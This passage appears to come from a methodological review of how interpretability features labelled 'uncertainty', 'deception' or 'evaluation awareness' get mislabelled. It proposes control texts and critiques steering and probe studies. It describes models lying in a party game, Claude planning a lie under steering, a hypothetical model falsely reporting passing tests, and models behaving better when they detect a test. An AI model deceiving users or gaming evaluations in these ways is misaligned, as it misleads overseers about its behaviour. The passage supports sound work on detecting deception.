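In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) selected features by total activation, and their results were similarly ambiguous. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another reasoning model, on mathematics problems in two modes. In thinking mode the model wrote out its working before the solution, and in non-thinking mode they forced it to leave the working empty. They trained a separate autoencoder for each mode and took the 20 features with the greatest total activation. They then pooled the tokens on which these features fired and kept the 100 highest activations.

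In thinking mode, a feature called F4416 supplied 82% of these top tokens on easy problems, 96% on medium ones and 100% on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign of exploratory reasoning and self-correction. But F4416 was bound to dominate a list of the highest activations whatever it detected, because its typical activation was about 74, compared with about 53 for the runner-up. In non-thinking mode, a feature they describe as formatting mathematical notation also supplied 100% of the top tokens on hard problems.

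The published examples give a better idea of what F4416 responds to. One is a trial-and-error calculation that includes "8.97 squared is about 80.4609". Another contains "Wait, let's see", and a third includes "Maybe this approach isn't working". The study categorises tokens only for all 20 features combined. In thinking mode, 5.5% to 6.9% of those tokens are reasoning words, such as "therefore", "step" and "solve". Hedges have no separate category, so the breakdown doesn't show how often F4416 fires on them.

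The examples fit at least three readings: exploration, stock phrases such as "let's see", or this model's chatty style in mathematics. Comparing the modes can't show which is right, because emptying the working removes all three.

Suppressing F4416 is also inconclusive. It reduced the frequency of 16 markers, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps", by about 19 per 1,000 tokens, but suppressing a feature that represents only the markers would have the same effect. The output also became five times as long and more repetitive, and only 10% of the solutions kept the required answer format. With this much disruption, the drop in markers is weak evidence of an effect on reasoning in particular.

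A crossed design could separate the three readings. One text could show exploration without chatty phrases, such as "Case 1 gives x = 4. Then 3x + 7 = 19, but the equation requires 16. Case 1 fails, and case 2 gives x = 3." Another could use the phrases without mathematics, such as "Wait, let's see who's at the door." A third could use the style without exploration, such as "Okay, so 12 times 12 is 144, and half of that is 72." If F4416 represents exploratory reasoning, it should fire on many texts of the first type and rarely on the other two. The researcher should record its activation throughout each text, because the feature might fire only after the failed step.

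### Knowledge features that fire before the answer

Researchers can avoid the model's hedges by measuring activations before it writes any. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), using Gemma 2 models and the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the model for facts about each entity, such as the director of a film. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active on the last token of the name.

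For each feature *i* and entity type *t*, they compared how often the feature fired on unknown and known names:

$$s_i^t = f_i^{\text{unknown},\,t} - f_i^{\text{known},\,t}$$

*f* is the fraction of names on which the feature was active. They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types, which ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as films. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. A reversed version of the score selected a feature for known names.

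In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Hedge words can't explain this difference, because the sentences contain none and the model has not yet begun to answer. The features also behaved as expected on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

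The features also influenced what the chat version of the model wrote. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about LeBron James. Strengthening random features provided a comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

"Unknown entity" is therefore a much better-supported label than "uncertainty" would be for a feature found through hedged text. The feature could still represent unfamiliar names, since entities that a model knows little about tend to have rare names. One way to check would be to ask for facts about famous people that the model can't supply. A feature for unfamiliar names should not activate on these questions. If the feature is measured at the name, the question should come first, because activations at the name can't depend on later text.

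The same study shows that measuring a feature before the answer does not guarantee a correct label. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict mistakes, measuring them just before the answer. The best one in Gemma 2B's chat version separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance. But in ordinary prose, the texts that activate this feature most include "for reasons unknown" and a report that a man's condition "was not disclosed". The feature responds to missing information in general, including information that other people lack, so "the model is unsure" would be too narrow a label.

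*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the entity experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear probe reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and the difference between the two groups' average activations gave 0.859. The paper describes these results as statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the feature's advantage is that people can interpret it. The intervals are wide enough that the probe could be considerably better.

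The causal result replicated less well. Changing the single feature had no effect on how appropriately the model refused. Removing 200 features at once had a harmful effect. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to none. The replication is evidence that the feature detects known entities, but not that changing it can make the model refuse when it should.

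### Controls for hedging

Three kinds of text help distinguish between features for hedge words, expressed doubt and the model's lack of knowledge.

| Control | Hedge-word feature | Expressed-doubt feature | Lack-of-knowledge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answer | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Hedged statement of a known fact | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Quoted hedge | Fires | Silent | Silent |

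Confident wrong answers are easy to collect. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave them to 23% to 40% of questions, depending on the dataset. Some will reflect a firm but false belief, in which case the model may have no uncertainty to detect. Sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the questions on which they disagree can help exclude these cases. The remaining confident wrong answers can then be compared with confident right answers to questions of the same form.

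For hedged statements of known facts, the researcher first checks that the model reliably answers the plain question, then adds a hedge, as in "Paris is perhaps the capital of France." A feature that fires here probably doesn't track the model's ignorance, but it may track the doubt the sentence expresses and not just the word "perhaps". Quoted hedges help separate these two possibilities, because a sentence like "The editor struck 'perhaps' from the headline" contains the word without expressing doubt.

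Comparing sincere hedges with quoted ones also requires texts with equal numbers of hedge words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a study of how models judge everyday moral dilemmas, includes a word list that can be used for this matching. Its hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". It also lists seven "boosters", words that express confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after finding that none of 200 sampled uses was a true hedge, but they warn that such exclusions may not suit other subjects.

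Their score needs changing for this purpose. It subtracts hedges from boosters and divides by the length of the text, so 100 words with three of each score zero, the same as 100 words with neither. For matching, the researcher should count hedges separately, and preferably count each word, since a feature may fire on "perhaps" but not on "might". Their rules also skip a hedge that closely follows a negation, but these cases should count because a feature for the word "likely" could still fire on "not likely". The rules ignore capital letters, so the month of May counts as a hedge unless someone removes it. The list can also miss phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which need a manual check.

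For reasoning traces, the list also needs markers such as "wait", "hmm" and "let's see", which are among the 16 that Cheng and colleagues counted. The researcher also needs a way to identify reconsideration that doesn't depend on those words. In the moral-dilemma study, two people read 100 traces and judged whether the model had genuinely reconsidered its verdict or had only hedged. They agreed on 89.5% of the traces (Cohen's κ = 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A researcher can use judgements like these to assemble two groups of traces that hedge equally often, one where the model reconsidered and one where it didn't, and compare a feature's activity between them.

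## Fiction and role-play mistaken for deception

Lies are easier to recognise in stories than in most other writing. A successful lie in an email looks like any other sentence, whereas a novelist usually lets the reader know that a character is lying. Many passages that are recognisably about lying therefore come from fiction and film dialogue, and a labeller may mistake a feature that responds to that kind of writing for a "deception" feature.

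Experiments on deception have a similar bias. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that chat models are trained to be honest and seldom lie unprompted, so researchers commonly put them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. If the honest texts used for comparison come from ordinary conversation, contrastive selection may rank features for invented scenarios as highly as features for lying. Even the honest texts can involve pretence. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception with probes, the honest half of one pair of honest and deceptive instructions begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world."

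### Four readings of the label

A feature labelled "deception" may respond to words such as "lie" and "pretext", to dishonesty as a topic, to a character who lies, or to the model's own attempt to mislead its reader. A safety auditor usually wants a feature for the last of these. Each can occur without the others. A dictionary entry for "lie" contains only the word, and a newspaper column about trust in politicians can be about dishonesty without containing a lie. A spy in a thriller lies to a border guard, but the novelist isn't trying to fool anyone. A model that tells a user "All the tests pass" without having run them misleads its reader, with no fictional character and no mention of deception.

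Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 3446 in an autoencoder for layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one about words and the other about a topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the feature "words related to deception and manipulation", while GPT-4o mini, using the same prompt, described sensationalism and manipulation in media narratives. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "excuse", "hysteria", "baseless", "pretext" and "falsehood". People use these words to accuse others of dishonesty and have little reason to use them when lying. An auditor who searches Neuronpedia for "deception" could easily mistake the feature for one that detects lies by the model, although neither label describes it that way.

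Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, started from words about secrecy and ended with a claim about the model's behaviour. They studied Qwen3-4B with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate what part of a layer computes. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret key, an instruction such as that the key "needs to stay hidden", and a user's request for the key. They traced connections from words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" to features linked with concealment, secrecy or negation. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the key, which left 112 "deception features".

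Lim and colleagues counted a response as deceptive whenever the model did not reveal the key. That would include a garbled reply, or an answer such as "I can't share that", which keeps a secret without lying. The two features with the most influence on the others were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", which describe the task better than "deception" does. The steering results also fit the "deception" label poorly. Suppressing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal every key it had withheld, but amplifying them also made it reveal 50% of those keys, while making it withhold 21% of the keys it had previously revealed.

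### Anthropic's 2024 features

Several of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet relate to deception, including "biding time / hiding strength", "treacherous turns" and "secrecy or discreetness". For each, they published five of the 20 passages that activated it most. All five for "biding time" appear to come from stories or scripted dialogue, including the line "I've been biding my time to seek the perfect moment for revenge." But four of the five for "treacherous turns" look like commentary on real life, such as company acquisitions and prosecutors who go back on their word. It is therefore plausible that the first feature responds to fiction rather than deception, but much less so for the second. The passages for "secrecy" include dialogue about covert operations, but also a remark that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym, which is discreet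 but not dishonest.

The passages can't show whether these features are active when Claude misleads a user, because they came from the autoencoder's training data, which contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with people. Steering gave some evidence about Claude's own behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude used a scratchpad to plan a lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature can make Claude write as a liar would, but a model playing a schemer would produce a similar plan.

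In another experiment, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have forgotten it, though its architecture makes that impossible. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. The passages that activate it most strongly include "Lambert found himself in a terrible quandary." When the researchers held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This is a better test of deception than a spy story, because nobody had assigned Claude a character. Still, Claude may have taken the request as an invitation to play along. A search restricted to features labelled "deception" would also have missed the dilemma feature.

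Fiction-related features may also be active when nobody has asked for a story. Templeton and colleagues found that questions to Claude about itself activated features for destructive AI, ghosts and entrapment, even after they filtered out features that responded to similar questions about the weather. They concluded that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI. An ordinary chat can therefore activate a feature learned from stories about deceitful robots, even when Claude is telling the truth.

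Templeton and colleagues declined to infer from these features that Claude was deceptive. They distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying in the real world. They expected to find such features because the training text surely included "countless stories of humans betraying each other". They said their work did not show that any of the features was useful for safety, and that a more interesting question was when the features activate.

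### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to opposing sides and one player is a hidden leader. They gave each model an invented transcript of earlier play that put it in the sixth round as the leader of the Fascists. The other players demanded that it reveal its side, and it would probably lose if it told the truth. A law in the game forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon offenders.

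All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six models tested in a version that replaced the political parties with snails and slugs. These results show that lying is easy to elicit under these conditions, but they give little information about how often each model lies, because a model that lies in one game out of ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 games. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few for meaningful confidence intervals, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

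The team then examined Gemma Scope features that had machine-written labels related to deception. Four were inactive in most of the games where the model lied: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only feature 5665, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

The inactivity is stronger evidence against some of these labels than others. "Misinformation in news contexts" names a topic, so we shouldn't expect that feature to respond to a lie in a party game. "Deception and betrayal" is harder to defend, because the model's character was deceiving the other players. That feature could still respond to commentary about dishonesty, as the GPT-2 feature seems to. The secrecy feature may have responded to the game's hidden identities, whether or not anyone lied about them. Running the same transcript with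 a leader who confesses would help to separate the effect of hidden identities from that of lying. If the feature is equally active on the confession, the setting explains its activity better than the lie does.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with features supplied by Goodfire, an interpretability company. They tested more than 100 features related to deception. In the snail version, the model kept claiming "I am a Snail" when it was the Slugmaster, even with these features turned down to the minimum setting of −1. Turning up the features they tested in that direction did not stop the lies either. Steering a feature for bananas, however, did keep the model from mentioning bananas. The team says steering may have failed on deception because the labels were wrong or because the lie depended on many features at once.

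The game is also fiction, and bluffing is a normal part of it. The other players existed only in the transcript, and the researchers who read the output already knew which side the model was on. A feature that perfectly tracked the model's attempts to mislead its actual reader could therefore have stayed inactive throughout. The experiment can show whether a feature responds to a lying character, but not whether it would detect a lie told to a user. The same problem applies to the team's insider trading simulation, where the features that best separated responses concerned subjects such as securities regulation.

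### Truthfulness under steering

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got large effects from steering features with similar labels in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. To investigate why models sometimes claim to be conscious, they prompted the model to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial they steered two to four features related to deception or role-play. The model answered yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them.

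They then applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of the answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison, which included law, health and proverbs. Berg and colleagues argue that an effect this broad suggests a general honesty axis rather than a narrow artefact of style. They also steered the features on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, to check whether the steering was just loosening the model's safety training. They report no systematic effect, although the average toxicity rating rose from 1.00 under suppression to 2.05 under amplification, on a scale of 1 to 5.

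The breadth of the effect is good evidence against an artefact confined to one subject or to talk about consciousness, but it doesn't exclude role-play. If amplification makes the model speak as a character, that character may repeat misconceptions on any subject. Two of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually are explicitly about role-play. One is labelled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", and the other concerns instructions to maintain a role by concealing the model's artificial nature. Each trial in the combined condition drew several features from a mixed set, so the TruthfulQA scores can't be attributed to the deception features alone.

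Berg and colleagues also argue that role-play doesn't explain the consciousness claims. If the model were playing a conscious character, they reason, amplifying the features should produce more claims of consciousness, but it produced fewer. This argument assumes that the labels are right and that the role is a conscious being. The features might instead strengthen the role of a machine that denies consciousness. One answer under amplification was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", which a robot in a film could say. Berg and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may be role-playing its denials. If role-play can produce either claims or denials, the direction of the effect can't rule it out.

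The TruthfulQA comparison also lacks two baselines, the score without steering and the score when random features are steered. If the unsteered model also scored 44%, suppression achieved nothing and amplification made the answers worse, as many disturbances might. Luikham (2026) shows in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* that random steering can have a large effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, subtracting one deception direction turned 86% of fabricated answers honest and subtracting another turned 97% honest, but subtracting random directions still turned 35% honest on average. These figures are imprecise because they come from a small number of scenarios. Still, without a random baseline, nobody can tell how much of an effect is specific to deception.

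The scoring also fails to separate honesty from accuracy. Berg and colleagues asked the judge to rate each answer "truthful or deceptive", with no category for mistakes, so a model that sincerely repeated a misconception would have counted as deceptive. A feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" appears in both their study and The Secret Agenda, but adjusting it did not stop the lies in The Secret Agenda's game. The two studies used different tasks and steering strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do make "general honesty control" a risky description.

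A better test would steer the role-play features and the deception features separately, with random features as a comparison. It would also ask the model to play a scrupulously accurate character, such as a reference librarian. Amplifying the features should leave the librarian's answers accurate if the features control how fully the model takes on a role, but should lead the librarian to give false answers if they control deception.

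### Role-play and ground truth

Measuring how often a feature detects or misses deception requires examples known to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack such examples for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. An actor on stage says false things without meeting this definition, because the audience knows the lines are part of a play. Similarly, a model's false statements may not meet the definition if the model treats the prompt as a writing exercise.

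Smith and colleagues take their main example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House and gives it an incident to conceal. The President then asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, keeps his face calm and assures the President that everything is secure. Under MASK's rules, this answer would count as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation, since it described the agent's actions between the lines of speech.

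For further evidence, the researchers asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in deployment. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a comparison set of prompts from real users. When asked to guess each prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. Gemini also dropped its assigned persona almost every time the researchers told it to stop role-playing.

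None of this proves that Gemini was treating the scene as fiction when it answered the President. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a question about plausibility can draw the model's attention to the artificial setting, and that a model may be able to leave a role it wasn't aware of playing. By contrast, when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They suggest that this prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

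An answer can also be deliberately false without being an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think this was a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter. A rule that labels every deliberate wrong answer as deception would misclassify these cases.

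Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a related argument about a simulation in which GPT-4 plays an investment manager, trades on an insider tip and hides this from its boss. He argues that the experiment does not show that the model developed a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform. He compares this to a person reading a misleading script that someone else wrote. However, his definition of deceit allows the goal to come from outside, so a lie told in a role can still count as deceit if the system intends to mislead the recipient. Both arguments leave open whether any particular role-played lie is deception.

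Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports in the trading scenario: denying a trade the model made, which protects the gains, and admitting to a trade it didn't make, which has no benefit. If the model tends to give only the useful false report, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects its choice. The same comparison can separate a feature for deception from one for false statements in general. But it can't distinguish deception by the model from deception by a character it is playing, because a well-written dishonest trader would also prefer the useful false report.

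Wrong labels in the test set can make a good feature look bad. Suppose a researcher collects 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", but in 60 of them the model is writing fiction. A feature that perfectly tracks attempts to mislead the user will fire on only the other 40, so it will appear to miss 60% of cases. A feature for lying characters will fire on all 100. The researcher would then choose the lying-character feature and trust it to monitor real conversations.

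Smith and colleagues explain that looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent does not avoid the problem. One could argue that a role-playing model is always saying something it knows to be false, even when its character tells the truth, or that fiction isn't false at all. They see some promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, but warn that behaviour outside the laboratory often has even more possible explanations.

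Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector developed on role-play could work on real deception, but they argue that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples. Luikham's study provides some evidence on a narrower question, whether lies told on instruction resemble lies told without instruction because the scenario rewards them. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance gave 0.011. A classifier trained on the uninstructed lies averaged 98% accuracy across honest and deceptive replies in the instructed set, while one trained on the instructed lies reached 89% at best on the uninstructed set. When classifiers had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, one trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications.

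The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common, but training on instructed lies does not reliably replace training on the other kind. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both kinds, and Luikham did not confirm that they were realistic. Because honest and deceptive replies came from similar scenarios, a feature for invented settings could not explain the classifiers' success, although a feature for lying characters could.

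### Control texts for deception

Five kinds of text can help distinguish between features for fiction, for dishonesty as a topic, and for people who lie. The table gives an invented example of each kind and shows how each feature should respond. None of the examples contains a word such as "lie" or "deceive", so a feature for those words should not activate on any of them.

| Control | Example | Fiction | Topic of dishonesty | Someone lies |
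|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fiction | The smuggler opened the crate and showed the captain all forty stolen clocks. | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Deceptive non-fiction | Survey: damp in both bedrooms. Landlord's email to tenants: "The flat is completely dry." | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Sarcasm | Lovely, another three-hour meeting. Exactly what my Friday needed. | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Hypothetical | If a supplier claimed to have shipped parts that were still in his warehouse, how would you find out? | Silent | Fires | Silent |
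| Reported lie | The inquiry found that the minister denied any contract a week after signing one. | Silent | Fires | Fires |

Honest fiction and deceptive non-fiction are the most important test texts because they reverse the usual association between fiction and deception. A full crossed design also needs deceptive fiction and honest non-fiction. The deceptive texts must contain enough information for the model to identify the lie. For example, a landlord's email that contradicts a survey would look honest if the survey were left out. The deceptive texts should also come from many settings. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for scam emails in Claude, so a test set made up mostly of scams could confound deception with scam emails instead of fiction.

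Sarcasm tests whether a feature responds to statements that are literally false but not meant to be believed. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for sarcastic praise, and its top passages include "Well I guess you are just much much smarter than us." A deception feature should not fire on such remarks unless the listener is meant to believe them. Comparing a hypothetical lie with a reported one tests whether a feature distinguishes imagined lies from lies that someone told. Predictions for the hypothetical lie are less certain than for the other cases, because a model may represent an imagined lie in much the same way as a real one. If a feature fires on both, "descriptions of lying" is a safer label than "lying".

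Testing whether a feature tracks the model's own attempts to mislead its reader requires the model's own output, because in all of these texts the model is reading about other people. Ideally, the same false sentence would appear in two settings. In one, a user asks for a scene in which an engineer covers up a failed test, and the model writes "All the tests pass." In the other, the model has run real tests for a user and seen them fail, but reports "All the tests pass." If the feature is equally active on both sentences, it doesn't distinguish a character's lie from a lie to the user. If it is active only on the report to the user, it may track the model's own deception, but the two requests also differ in genre, so each should have an honest version for comparison.

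The researcher should also check that the model finds the second setting believable. It can help to ask the model the plausibility questions that Smith and colleagues used, both about this setting and about prompts from real users, and compare the answers. It is safer to do this in a separate conversation, because the questions could make the model suspicious before it writes the report.

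## Syntax, format and topic mistaken for the concept

Every text has a grammatical form, a layout and a subject, so these cues are easier to overlook than hedging words or fictional creatures. A researcher can remove the obvious keywords from two sets of texts and still leave one set in the past tense, in multiple-choice format, or mostly about medicine. Contrastive selection may then rank features for that difference as highly as features for the concept.

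### Syntax

Suppose a feature's top-activating texts are full of official apologies such as "Mistakes were made", and a labeller calls it "evading responsibility". The feature may only detect the passive voice. Two sentences isolate the grammar:

- The treasurer lost the receipts.
- The receipts were lost by the treasurer.

"The treasurer lost the receipts" and "The receipts were lost by the treasurer" both blame the treasurer, so a feature for evasion should fire on neither, while a feature for the passive voice should fire on the second. "Somehow the receipts vanished while I was at lunch" is evasive but in the active voice, so only the evasion feature should fire on it.

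Two LessWrong posts by the same contributor made comparisons of this kind on a larger scale. *A black box made less opaque part 2* used GPT-2 Small, and *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* added Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times the size. The 688 short texts covered categories such as arithmetic, Python code, social-media posts and formal prose. Most came in three versions with the same meaning, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". What the posts call syntax therefore includes symbols, emoji and choice of words as well as grammar.

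For each version of each category, the contributor looked for "specialist" features. A feature's score was the number of texts in that group on which its activation reached 5, minus the number of texts from other categories on which it did. Other versions of the same category did not count against a feature, so one that responded to arithmetic in every form could still score well. The contributor then compared the top five specialists for each pair of versions using Jaccard similarity:

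$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two lists of features. Identical lists score 1, while lists of five score 0.25 if they share two features and 0.11 if they share one. The average was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialist. For simple arithmetic in GPT-2, the leading specialist was feature 7029 for the symbolic version and feature 4163 for both worded versions. If feature 4163 does not activate on "8-3", "arithmetic in words" would be a better label for it than "arithmetic".

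The posts conclude that specialists detect form and not meaning. The overlap is low compared with 1 but high compared with chance. Two lists of five drawn at random from GPT-2's 24,576 features would almost never share a feature, yet about two thirds of the pairs did. The results are consistent with most specialists responding to form and some responding to whatever the versions have in common.

The contributor also found that specialist features from an earlier pilot mostly responded weakly to the new texts, even when the category was the same. The exceptions were features for categories with distinctive symbols, such as posts full of emoji. The pilot, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, had found a "maths" feature that fired mainly on operators such as + and =, and a "Python" feature that fired on closing brackets and keywords. It used only 70 texts, and LessWrong's automated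 screening rejected the write-up under a rule against reliance on language models.

These findings come from one person's exploratory work, and the contributor is only moderately confident that they apply to other models. The contributor describes the activation threshold of 5 as somewhat arbitrary, and it may not be equivalent across autoencoders. In Gemma, a single short text activated between 7% and 38% of the features, compared with about 1% in GPT-2. Gemma's rate is surprisingly high for a sparse autoencoder and needs an explanation before anyone relies heavily on the Gemma figures.

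Features for form can still affect the model's output. In the contributor's test on one layer of Gemma, switching off the specialist for Spanish changed about 91% of the model's completions, while switching off the specialists for formal English changed almost none.

Grammatical number allows a stricter test, because people agree on which nouns are plural. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) examines how a small model, Pythia-70M, predicts verbs such as "is" or "are" after a phrase like "the men in the park". It describes features for plural nouns and others that promote plural verbs. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model predict singular verbs, and the reverse intervention also worked. The singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the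 default. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

The model also had more features that fired on plural nouns than features that affected the verb. A feature can therefore fire on plural nouns without playing any part in agreement. Reading the activating texts can show that a feature fires on plural nouns, but not that it makes the verb plural.

Even the label "plural noun" can be too broad. One feature seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", and not plural nouns in general. This reverses the usual confound, because a feature that looked purely grammatical depended partly on meaning. Testing "child", "children", "chair" and "chairs" would separate number from humanness. Another feature helped to produce plural verbs only when other words came between the subject and the verb. Testing only "The child plays" and "The children play" would have missed both restrictions.

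Solinsky and Pakhomov also warn against relying on one pair of verbs. "Is" and "are" often introduce "-ing" forms, while "has" and "have" often introduce past participles, so a feature that affects only one pair may concern tense rather than number.

### Format

Two versions of one question isolate format:

- Can I freeze cooked rice?
- Question: Can I freeze cooked rice? (A) Yes (B) No Answer:

The plain question is like those people type into chat windows, while the other looks like an item from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This matters for research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Researchers often look for this ability by comparing a model's activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary requests, but the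 two sets differ in layout as well as purpose.

Most of the evidence about this confound comes from linear probes, not sparse autoencoder features. This evidence is relevant to labelling because probes and contrastive selection both pick out whatever separates two sets of texts. But a probe result does not show how any particular feature behaves.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using a 2×2 design that crossed purpose (evaluation or deployment) with format (structured or free-form). The structured evaluation texts were questions from three benchmarks, and the free-form ones were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue comprehension. The free-form deployment texts were requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For the structured deployment texts, another language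 model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, keeping the user's original task.

The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that two probes classified as evaluation.

| Text | Purpose | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
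| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests that Devbunova had matched for length. It mistook nearly all the user requests for evaluation when they were put in the benchmark layout, and it failed to recognise any of the test dialogues as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in formal academic prose without that layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to a formal tone.

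The rewriting itself introduced a confound. Some of the reformatted requests initially contained filled-in answers, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94% or 95%. Leaving the answers in would have led the study to underestimate the effect of format.

The paired probe's training data included all four kinds of text, so layout no longer predicted the label. The probe's success is the main argument against the claim that evaluation awareness is only sensitivity to format. Devbunova concludes that a probe can recover a real signal about context when its training data separates context from format.

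The reply is only partly convincing, because the test texts came from the same four collections as the training texts. The paired probe may have learned to recognise the collections. It classified every opening turn of a dialogue correctly, even though an opening turn alone gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety, and both classified every prompt as deployment. A bare harmful request may give the model little reason to suspect a test, but this result is hardly evidence that either probe detects evaluation in general. A stronger test would hold out whole collections from training.

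Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same 2×2 texts to test whether models could tell evaluation from deployment when asked directly. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508, close to chance, on the crossed texts. The best of the 32 models reached 0.622 on the crossed texts. Apparent awareness in a model's answers can therefore depend on format, as probe results can.

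Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal withstands rewriting better than the model's answers do. On a different set of questions, a probe trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that badly reduced the accuracy of the model's answers. But several of these rewrites only added instructions before or after the original question, leaving most of its wording intact. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.993 on the same set. It associated words such as "choice" and "would" with the test questions, and "write" and "message" with ordinary use. The probe's high score may therefore reflect vocabulary.

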